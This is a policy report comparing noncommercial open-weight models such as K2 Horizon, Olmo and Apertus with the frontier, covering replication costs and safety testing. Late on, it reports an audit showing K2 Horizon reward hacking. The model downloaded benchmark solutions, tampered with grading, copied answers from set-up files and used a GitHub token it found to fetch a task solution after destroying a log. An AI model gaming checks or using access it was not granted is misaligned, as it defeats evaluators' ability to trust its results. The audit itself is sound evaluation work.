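Index revisions cause the most obvious errors. When testers replace tests that have become too easy, every model's score drops, so a lag calculated from an old score for one model and a new score for another is meaningless. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that a revision in January 2026 cut the top score on the Artificial Analysis index from 73 to 50. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder, and the same model scored 50 on version 4.3 of the index a few months later.

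Public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than their public results suggest, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% on 4 September 2026, and again to 45% in version 4.3.

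Unreleased models also make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Companies sometimes hold back their best model for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Suppose a company has a capability for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability for seven months before anyone outside could use an open equivalent. An agreement to withhold capabilities would start from the date the company first had them.

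Other factors make noncommercial models look further behind than they are. Testers rarely put much effort into getting the best performance from an open model, whereas a determined user can adapt it to one task. The Artificial Analysis index is also mostly in English, so it understates the abilities of models such as Apertus and Jais, whose developers put much of their effort into other languages.

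### The best open-weight models

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses one fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index to calculate how far each model that set a new open-weight record lagged the frontier. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag instead rose slightly from its October 2025 figure of three months, or 7 points.

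Governments care more about cyber capabilities than about a general average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested whether models can find and exploit flaws in computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

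AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had since caught up somewhat. But the proprietary models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI treated them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer networks than tasks.

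Later measurements suggest that the cyber gap has stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a study of 16 October 2026 that placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cyber, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, as The Decoder reported. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did not estimate a lag in months, but judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release and was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months on a new test outside cyber, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

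A lag of seven months may therefore be a better assumption than four for an agreement about cyber capabilities. These measurements don't show how far Ai2 or MBZUAI lag, because their models did not set the open-weight records.

### K2 Horizon before and after the revision

MBZUAI released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, and Artificial Analysis gave the 375-billion-parameter flagship a score of 47. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index. Within days, LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a third-party listing, showed a score of 37.8. Artificial Analysis later gave the model 31, and the tests listed with that score suggest it was measured on version 4.3.

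Other models' scores fell too. The table compares scores from shortly before the revision with those on version 4.3. The earlier figures for the three strongest models come from Artificial Analysis, and those for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Willison (2026).

| Model | Weights | August or early September 2026 | Version 4.3 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 66 | 53 | 80% |
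| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | 51 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 61 | 47 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | Open, commercial | 53 | 36 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 52 | 38 | 73% |
| K2 Horizon | Open, noncommercial | 47 | 31 | 66% |

Most of K2 Horizon's 16-point fall comes from a change in the tests. The leader, Fable 5.1, lost 13 points, so the gap between them grew from 19 points to 22. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 17, which suggests that the harder and more private tests lower the scores of weaker or open models in general, and K2 Horizon's no more than the others'.

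Changes in the tests used explain some of the rest. The model card *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), compares K2 Horizon with several competitors. On a banking task that required software tools, K2 Horizon scored 34.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 31.1%. Version 4.3 replaced that test with a broader one about office software. On the public edition of the new test, K2 Horizon scored 25.3% and Luna 33.5%. Version 4.2 had already dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which K2 Horizon was less than four points behind Luna.

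The same results show that the lag depends heavily on the ability tested. K2 Horizon beat GLM-5.2 on one test of tool use, by 65.3% to 59.9%, but scored only 8.6% on research-level physics, against GLM-5.2's 20.9%. IFM calls the model "competitive with closed frontier models", but the closed models in its comparison are Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models.

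Newer proprietary models are harder to compare with K2 Horizon, which scored 31 on version 4.3. By November 2026, version 5 had replaced that version, and Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, so these scores can't be compared directly with K2 Horizon's. The closest comparison on a shared version is with their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 53 and 48 on version 4.3.

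Only the older version provides usable dates for measuring the lag in months. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, scored at least 51 on that version. K2 Horizon's score of 47 came on 3 September, so a proprietary model had passed its level about six months earlier. The lag would be longer if an older model had already reached 47, which is possible. GLM-5.2 had also passed 47 by mid-June, so K2 Horizon trailed the best commercial open-weight models by at least two and a half months.

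Commercial developers therefore published first, as the twelve-month example assumes, and the margin was wide. Willison reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 52. It has one-fourteenth as many parameters as K2 Horizon, although it uses slightly more for each token.

But K2 Horizon scored 31, well above the median of 18 for open-weight models in its size class at the time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis named an Nvidia model the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26. If both scores came from the same version of the index, as the date suggests, a university institute in Abu Dhabi had published a stronger open model than any American company.

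### Olmo, Apertus and Falcon

The rest of the group is much further behind. LLMBase's page *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists the Ai2 model at 13.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. That score is probably from the version of the index introduced in January 2026, when the leading model scored 50. LLMBase is a secondary source, and three of the ten test results it lists are exactly zero, which may mean that some tests failed to run.

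Scores on individual tests give a rough estimate of the lag. Olmo 3.1 came out on 12 December 2025 and scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic had reported 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which would make the lag about 18 months, although the test settings differed. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, Olmo scored 77.3%. No proprietary model came near that before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the lag in mathematics was at most 15 months. Olmo is a small model that a researcher can run on one good machine, and Ai2 never intended it to outperform all other models.

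There is less evidence about Apertus's lag. Hernández-Cano and colleagues claimed results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual benchmarks, but they compared it with other open models rather than the proprietary frontier. Apertus has no score in the open-weight records, so a lag of more than a year in general English-language ability is only a reasonable guess.

TII once came closer to the top of the open-weight rankings, though not to the frontier. Epoch AI gives Falcon-40B, released in May 2023, a score of 103.5, which is 22 points below the GPT-4 released two months earlier. The gap between the best open and closed models in 2026 is about a third as large. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train GPT-4. Since then TII has turned to smaller models. The largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1R,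 a reasoning model from January 2026, has 7 billion. These models are designed to perform well for their size and don't compete for the overall lead.

Newer index versions hardly cover these models. Artificial Analysis shows no version 5 score for Olmo 3.1 or K2-V2. Of the 110 models Raschka tracks, only 15 had a version 5 total in early November 2026. Testing costs money, and testers start with the models people use most. If a noncommercial developer reached a worrying level of capability in some narrow field, a general index might not be the first place anyone noticed it.

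### Why the gap may be growing

Pre-training compute doesn't explain the gap between noncommercial developers and Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, both of which were within months of the frontier. The simple formula gives 5.1 × 10²⁴ for K2-V2 and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the Swiss model Apertus, which is much weaker than Kimi K2.5 despite using more compute. These totals don't account for architecture, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are mixture-of-experts models, which usually get more out of each operation than dense models like Apertus.

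Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, is a more likely cause. It includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, write working software and use tools, and the newer indexes give those abilities most of the weight. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Olmo before leaving Ai2 in 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of its size. He also wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and "falling further behind". He pointed to agentic workflows and to on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's corrections to its own attempts.

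Lambert was judging recipes rather than whole models, and he offered no measurements. But he knows the work very well and had little reason to disparage his own. He also admitted that Ai2 had been slow to respond to reasoning models in 2025, despite having done similar work earlier.

K2 Horizon is partial evidence against him. MBZUAI published the method behind its five specialists and the merged model, and the merged model scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on several tool-use tests. It would take another release or two to tell whether this was a single expensive push or the start of a trend. The proprietary companies are also improving quickly, so a noncommercial developer can improve a great deal each year and still fall further behind.

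### Biology as a possible exception

A nonprofit can realistically lead in biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Public archives hold much of the data, academic laboratories invented many of the methods, and a leading biological model costs far less to train than a leading chatbot.

The clearest case is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant et al., 2025) describes a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the K2 Horizon flagship. Evo 2 can process a million nucleotides at once, estimate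 whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and generate new sequences.

Arc, a nonprofit, had the most compute in genome models and published its weights, code and data. The largest comparable commercial model, ESM3 from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, had used about half as much compute on proteins, and the company released only its smallest version for download. In language models, by contrast, companies have the most compute and do not release their best weights.

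Arc excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the branch of life that includes people, animals and plants) from its model's training data because of the risk of misuse. As a result, the model predicts and generates these viruses' sequences poorly. Training is the last point at which the developer of an open model can apply a safeguard to every copy.

Which developers lead depends on the task. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the category of greatest concern, and 8 of those were fully open, though openness doesn't prove that a tool's developer was noncommercial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

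Companies are ahead in other areas, such as predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, reported that its proprietary drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of this task. Outsiders can't run the system to check the result. Developers can also move from the commercial group to the noncommercial one. In late 2025 the team at EvolutionaryScale, a commercial leader in protein models, joined Biohub, a philanthropic research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg.

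Biology has no counterpart to the ECI, so nobody can state these leads in months. A strong genome model is also not dangerous by itself, because anyone who wanted to do harm would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. General chatbots, where companies lead, may help more with the practical side. But if a nonprofit is first to develop some biological capability, an agreement among the large AI companies can't delay it, whatever the commercial open-weight developers do.

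### Too far behind, or close enough?

One argument is that noncommercial models are too weak to matter. Anyone who wants the most capable open model can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and would gain nothing from K2 Horizon or Olmo. The newest and least understood dangers appear at the frontier, where none of the noncommercial developers works. If Lambert is right that these developers keep falling further behind, the argument is stronger, because they need less attention each year.

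This argument is convincing as long as Chinese companies continue to publish. It also assumes that a model's rank is what matters, but some dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The existence of better models did not protect people running an old version of Firefox.

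A developer that trails the frontier eventually passes every fixed level, even if the gap grows each year. Suppose the frontier reaches a dangerous level today and rises by 14 points a year, while a noncommercial developer is 14 points behind.

| Noncommercial developer's progress | Time until it reaches the level | Distance from the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 12 months | 14 points |
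| 10 points a year | 17 months | 20 points |
| 7 points a year | 24 months | 28 points |

In the last row, the developer falls twice as far behind but still reaches the level in two years. Only a developer that stopped improving would never reach it. Even if Lambert is right about the trend, a capability that frightened governments in April 2026 could be in a fully open model by 2028.

Lower prices also make a given level of capability more accessible. When AISI ran its simulated network attack, one attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but its users could afford about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude. Open models that noncommercial developers host on their own or donated computers may cost the user nothing.

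Neither answer settles the matter unless we also know when the danger will have passed. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and some can prepare quickly. Software companies, for example, can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them. If that takes five months, a noncommercial model released six or more months after the closed ones adds little danger. But hospitals and water companies often run old systems for years, and a country might need even longer to improve its defences against a biological threat. For dangers like those, a lag of 18 months is too short to justify leaving any developer out of an agreement.

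## Replication experiments and what published training recipes give away

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish can withhold the weights and still fully explain how it trained the model. How much withholding the weights delays others depends on the money and time needed to reproduce the model. Since 2019, outsiders have usually reproduced small models and late training stages within days or months. GPT-3 needed far more computing power, and nobody released a model of its size for about two years.

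### GPT-2 and its student copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI first released only a 124-million-parameter version because it feared that people would use the larger one to produce fake news and spam. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI added a 355-million-parameter version that spring, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. It withheld the training data and training code, but its paper described the model's design and how OpenAI had gathered the text. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already replicate the work, and hoped to limit how many did so at first.

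Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, soon tried to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he wrote that he had no funding. Google lent him the chips, and training took about a week. He planned to publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". On 13 June, after talking to OpenAI and others, he announced that he would not release it. Leahy had no customers or investors, so persuasion alone changed his mind. He admitted in an *Addendum* that his model was weaker than the original, but wrote that this did not affect his main argument that he should not undermine an early attempt at cautious publication.

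His restraint delayed a public copy by about seven weeks. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of OpenAI's full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. The two students, who had no experience with language models, adapted another group's public code, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and got results similar to OpenAI's on most test texts. OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Withholding the weights therefore kept a comparable model from the public for six months, instead of the nine that OpenAI's schedule allowed.

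An exact match is harder. Seven years after GPT-2's release, Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, was still trying to explain why his small GPT-2 models did worse than OpenAI's. One possible cause is the amount of training. OpenAI had about 10 billion tokens of text, four times what a later rule of thumb recommends for a model of 124 million parameters, and it did not publish how many times it trained on them.

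Willison noted in June 2024 that a GPT-2-class model cost about $20 to train from scratch, a price that fits the smallest version. The following month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a full-size version for $672, about a seventy-fifth of what the Brown students had used.

### Copies of GPT-3, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

GPT-3 was much harder to replicate. OpenAI's May 2020 paper gave the design, the number of training tokens and the mixture of sources, but OpenAI didn't release the weights or the data. Leahy and other volunteers founded EleutherAI that summer to replicate the model. They built their own dataset, the Pile, and then trained GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but never reached GPT-3's 175 billion. The usual formula gives about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-J, a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute. EleutherAI knew most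 of the recipe but lacked the hardware to train a model of GPT-3's size. BLOOM, the first model of that size that anyone could download, came from BigScience, a research collaboration with time on a French public supercomputer.

Meta's February 2023 paper on its LLaMA models listed the public sources of their training data and the proportion drawn from each. Within two months, the start-up Together and several academic partners had rebuilt the dataset as RedPajama, with 1.2 trillion tokens. Two Berkeley researchers used RedPajama to train OpenLLaMA. Meta had limited the original weights to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week, so OpenLLaMA gave people few abilities they didn't already have. Its main contribution was a licence that allowed commercial use.

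DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and described its reinforcement learning, but did not release the training data or code. Within days, a Berkeley project called TinyZero reproduced the basic effect of that training on a small model that solved number puzzles. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project rebuilt training data for one of R1's smaller versions, and by May its own 7-billion-parameter model roughly matched DeepSeek's. None of these projects retrained the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

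DAPO, a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides the best measure of what DeepSeek left out. Its researchers applied DeepSeek's published algorithm to the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, and the result scored 30% on the AIME mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. They reached 50% after working out several further techniques, and published the techniques, code and data. The missing details accounted for about 17 points, and a well-equipped team found them in less than two months.

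| Copy | Builder | Computing | Delay after the original | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's GPT-2 (2019) | One undergraduate | Borrowed chips for a week | 4 months | Full size but weaker, never released |
| OpenGPT-2 (2019) | Two master's students | About $50,000 | 6 months | Similar on most test texts |
| GPT-J (2021) | EleutherAI | Borrowed chips for about five weeks | 12 months | Close to a small GPT-3, far below the full one |
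| GPT-NeoX (2022) | EleutherAI | 96 borrowed chips | 20 months | One-ninth of GPT-3's size |
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | Public grant worth about €3 million | 25 months | GPT-3's size, generally weaker |
| OpenLLaMA (2023) | Two Berkeley researchers | Borrowed chips | Under 4 months | About equal to the smallest LLaMA |
| TinyZero (2025) | Berkeley team | Under $30 | Days | Basic effect only |
| DAPO (2025) | ByteDance and Tsinghua | Undisclosed | 2 months | Slightly better on one mathematics test |

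In January 2026, Ai2's SERA recipe lowered the cost of training coding agents, which are models that edit software by themselves. Training a useful agent specialised for a particular codebase costs about $400, and training one that rivals the best open-weight agents of its size costs up to $12,000. These figures cover only the last stage of training. Ai2 started from Alibaba's Qwen weights and used another company's open model to write the training examples.

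No outside group appears to have rerun Olmo 3 or K2 Horizon in full. This is weak evidence about whether the recipes work, because anyone who wants either model can download it, and a rerun would interest mainly people who study training. K2 Horizon's recipe is also very new. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) appeared on launch day, 3 September, but IFM wrote in the flagship's model card that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". They were public by the time the technical report came out in November, so the flagship was an ordinary open-weight model for up to two months.

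### What it would cost to repeat K2 Horizon

The cost of a rerun follows from the training compute:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600)

Pre-training and mid-training of the K2 Horizon flagship took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the run takes 1.7 million GPU-hours and costs $3.3 million to $5 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Pre-training alone accounts for 1.5 million of those hours, or $3 million to $4.5 million. MBZUAI used H200 chips, which have more memory than H100s but the same peak speed, so the estimate also applies to them.

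Forty percent may be optimistic, since Olmo 3's pre-training ran at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. At that rate, K2 Horizon would take 2.2 million GPU-hours and cost $4.4 million to $6.7 million. Even at 40 percent, 1,024 chips would need 68 days.

The estimate omits several costs that MBZUAI had to pay:

- **Synthetic text.** Other models wrote about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens. At an illustrative 20 cents per million tokens, this would cost $2 million. The true volume was larger, because for 3.2 trillion of those tokens the team kept the finished text and threw away the reasoning that came before it.
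- **Small experiments.** To choose the data mixture, the team trained 33 small models on each of three candidates. It ran further tests to set the learning rate and the batch size.
- **Failed stretches.** When the training loss jumped, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. It made 40 such rollbacks of more than 250 steps on the flagship, the deepest of 4,217 steps. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the repeated steps would have added 36% to pre-training. The real figure is probably much lower, although there were also many smaller restarts.
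- **Post-training.** Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the final training on worked demonstrations took 8.6. The demonstrations contained 330 billion tokens, which adds about 2% to the compute. For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to turn Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour.
- **Staff.** Engineers had to decide how far to roll back when automatic restarts kept failing at the same place.

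Someone who follows the recipe avoids most of the first two costs. MBZUAI published its synthetic pre-training text, but it did not redistribute the multilingual text, about 7% of the mixture, or the public datasets it took from others. Outsiders must also regenerate the data for the later stages, so they could make a model that closely resembles K2 Horizon, but probably not an exact copy.

### Which ingredients save a copier most

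Checkpoints save by far the most compute, because some of the training is already done. Starting from the flagship's last pre-training checkpoint skips nearly 90% of its training compute, so a developer that withholds a final model for safety reasons would achieve little if it published the late checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) offers 1,707 checkpoints from which anyone can resume training, but the saving is modest because they come from five small models. The smallest takes about a day to pre-train on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which costs about $1,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, which costs about $108,000.

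Post-training environments come next, at least for agents. An environment consists of a simulated workplace where a model practises, a set of tasks, and a program that grades them. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (2026) describes one for research agents, which answer questions by searching and reading many documents. A single training run can send about 10 million search queries, and commercial search services charge for each one. Ai2 collected the web pages in advance and served them from its own computers, which cut its search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for search results during an attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

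Ai2 published the environments with the model. The fees don't cover the chips or the work of building the environments, but anyone copying the method can use the published ones. The model has only 4 billion parameters, yet it beat the strongest earlier open research agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten tests. Ai2 also found that as few as 100 questions could improve an agent on a new kind of research task.

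Worked demonstrations can be just as valuable. *K2-Horizon* reports the flagship's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command-line terminal, during the last stages of training. The model passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% after training on the demonstrations. This final stage brought the largest gain with about 2% of the compute. Part of the gain came from learning the conventions of the test software, which rejected 3.26 badly formatted responses per attempt after merging but only 0.11 at the end.

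Pre-training data probably matters more than the settings for mixing it. MBZUAI attributed its largest gains to new and varied data, and predicted a difference of only about two points between its best and worst mixtures for a 32-billion-parameter model. The published comparison can still help someone copying the recipe avoid choosing the wrong mixture. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture with the most instruction-style data scored highest, at 40.5 against 36.6 for the mixture with the most web text. MBZUAI's scaling calculations predicted the reverse order for larger models, so it chose the web-heavy mixture, but it did not train a large model on each mixture to confirm the prediction. Technique can make a much bigger difference in reinforcement learning, as with DAPO's 17 points.

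Code and logs save engineering time, but a competent laboratory already has working code or can download someone else's. Logs are most useful when something goes wrong. In K2 Horizon's logs, the loss kept jumping near step 199,540, and training got past this point only after a rollback of about 3,500 steps. A laboratory copying the run on different hardware might never have the same problem.

### When recipes undercut other people's restraint

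The objection to publishing recipes is that one developer's caution achieves nothing if another explains how to make the same thing. This is convincing when the recipe is close to the frontier and the computing is cheap. DeepSeek-R1 met both conditions. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months earlier but hidden the method and the model's full reasoning. After DeepSeek described its method, researchers could try it for the price of a restaurant meal. But DeepSeek is a company, so holding noncommercial developers to safety pledges would not have prevented that publication.

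The objection is weaker for larger models. A run 200 times larger than K2 Horizon's would cost $670 million to $1 billion on the same assumptions. Good instructions would not enable a university or charity to pay that, but a rival company might be able to. Epoch AI estimated that most of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went on work other than the final training runs of released models. If other companies spend in similar proportions, a frontier recipe could save a rich competitor more than half its costs. Those who already own the chips therefore gain the most from a large model's recipe.

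Noncommercial developers have few frontier recipes to publish. K2 Horizon was released at least six months after a proprietary model of similar capability, so a leading company can't learn from its recipe how to reach the frontier, though it may find individual techniques it lacks. MBZUAI says it is the first to demonstrate merging specialists in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and any company that trains specialists separately could try the method.

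Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, comes closer to meeting both conditions. It was at the frontier of its field, and a rerun would cost roughly $3 million to $4.6 million, which a pharmaceutical company or a government laboratory could afford. If Arc had published everything except the weights, students and small groups would have been unable to reproduce the model, but organisations of that size could still have done so.

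The recipes also depend on other developers' models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated much of K2 Horizon's synthetic pre-training text. For the final demonstrations, MBZUAI used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the newly released Kimi K3, which it found improved the results. If Kimi K3's developer had withheld it, the same recipe would have produced a weaker model. This supports the possibility that restraint by commercial open-weight developers would slow noncommercial ones too.

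That dependence is only partial. In one of MBZUAI's methods, a second model with access to a task's reference solution gives the first model hints without revealing the answer. When the team reran failed tasks this way, the share with at least one successful attempt rose from 54% to 73%. A developer can therefore produce training examples that its teacher model could not have produced in a single attempt, although this takes more computing each time.

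Any cost barrier that remains after a recipe is published shrinks as training prices fall. The cost of training a full-size GPT-2 fell about 75-fold in five years. If K2 Horizon's cost fell as fast, a $4 million run would cost about $53,000 in 2031. Chips and software may not keep improving at that pace, but a developer who publishes the recipe and withholds only the weights should not expect that protection to last.

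### What outsiders can check

Supporters of full publication reply that people can't verify a developer's claims without the data and code. When MIT Technology Review covered GPT-2's staged release, Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Leahy and the Brown students needed only modest resources for their replications, which suggests that withholding the model did little to slow copying. Its effect on countermeasures research is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access.

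MBZUAI's audit of its flagship model, K2 Horizon, is a better example of what openness can reveal. The team checked for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended. K2 Horizon had made 712 attempts at the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and passed 500. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the passing attempts using the task, the reference solution and the grader's output, and flagged 24 of them, on 10 tasks. Counting those as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

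In eight of the 24 cases, the model read the expected answer in the task's set-up files. In five it copied a fix from the public repository of the software it was supposed to repair, and in another five it used correct results hidden in the files it was given. It downloaded the benchmark's own solution in four cases and tampered with the grading in two. Before one of the downloads, the model had accidentally destroyed the database log it was meant to recover. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, located the task in the benchmark's public repository and wrote "Jackpot!" in its notes.

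The audit covers one benchmark and relies on a single model as judge, so 66.9% is not a final figure. It also isn't comparable with other models' uncorrected scores. But MBZUAI volunteered a correction that made its model look worse, and it published the weights, evaluation code and method that others need to repeat the test.

Outsiders can also investigate where the behaviour came from. During reinforcement learning, the team put a GitHub token into the sandboxes where agents practised, so that the agents could make more requests. The token initially gave them access to the team's private repositories by mistake, and they could find solutions to their tasks there. Training may have rewarded the model for looking in those repositories. Researchers could test this by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which they could not do with the final weights alone.

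Published data also lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. Before training, MBZUAI searched its data for questions from the benchmarks it planned to report, and removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. Its software can't detect paraphrased or translated questions. An outsider with a better method could search the same data for questions it missed, which is impossible when a developer publishes only the model's weights.

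These checks require different materials from the ones that help copiers most. Repeating the audit requires the final weights and evaluation code, and looking for leaked test questions requires the pre-training data. Neither requires the post-training environments or the pipelines that generate demonstrations, so a developer worried about a particular capability could withhold those and still let outsiders check most of its claims. Studying the cause of the cheating is an exception because it requires the late checkpoints, which a developer can't publish while withholding the model. The developer could show them to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditors.

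## Safety tests and data filtering in noncommercial releases

MBZUAI's audit of K2 Horizon looked for cheating on a benchmark. Governments worry more about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network or carry out a harmful task by itself. Noncommercial developers publish less about these risks. Most of their safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data is harder to undo. EleutherAI and AISI did this in 2025 and made later tampering much slower, but their models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

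### What the developers document

The table shows what published safety tests cover for four families of models.

| Model | Tests of dangerous knowledge or behaviour | Outside testing | Rule for not releasing | Contact for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; jailbreak tests | None in the safety appendix | None in the safety appendix | None in the safety appendix |
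| Apertus | The same tests, run by Ai2 | By Ai2, after release | Not known | Not known |
| K2 Horizon | 88 sets of chat tests; 254 harmful tasks for agents | None among the safety results | None among the safety results | None among the safety results |
| Hermes 4 | A count of refusals | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The table doesn't cover TII's Falcon models, so it can't show whether a developer that signed the Seoul commitments tests more than the others.

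A gap in a technical report is weak evidence about what a developer does. Ai2 may run unpublished tests, and it may list a contact address on a website. But outsiders can't rely on a test without seeing the result. The missing document would breach a pledge that requires publication, but it would not show a breach of a pledge that requires only testing.

Ai2 comes closest to testing for dangerous knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues used 734 questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark on topics that are close to weapons development but not hazardous in themselves. Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, answered 67% correctly, compared with 64% for K2-V2, 56% for Apertus 70B and 76% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Guessing would give 25%. Ai2 instead reports the share of wrong answers as a safety score, so a model looks safer if it knows less, refuses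 to answer or formats the answer badly.

These percentages probably overstate what the models know. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Apertus scored only ten points higher, although its score also covers chemistry and cybersecurity.

The same tests show that a model can refuse more harmful requests while its hazardous knowledge also increases. Between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, the share of harmful requests that the reasoning model refused rose from 20% to 55% on one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and from 26% to 72% on another. Its WMDP accuracy also rose by two points. Someone who removed the refusals from Olmo 3.1 could therefore get slightly more hazardous knowledge from it than from Olmo 3.

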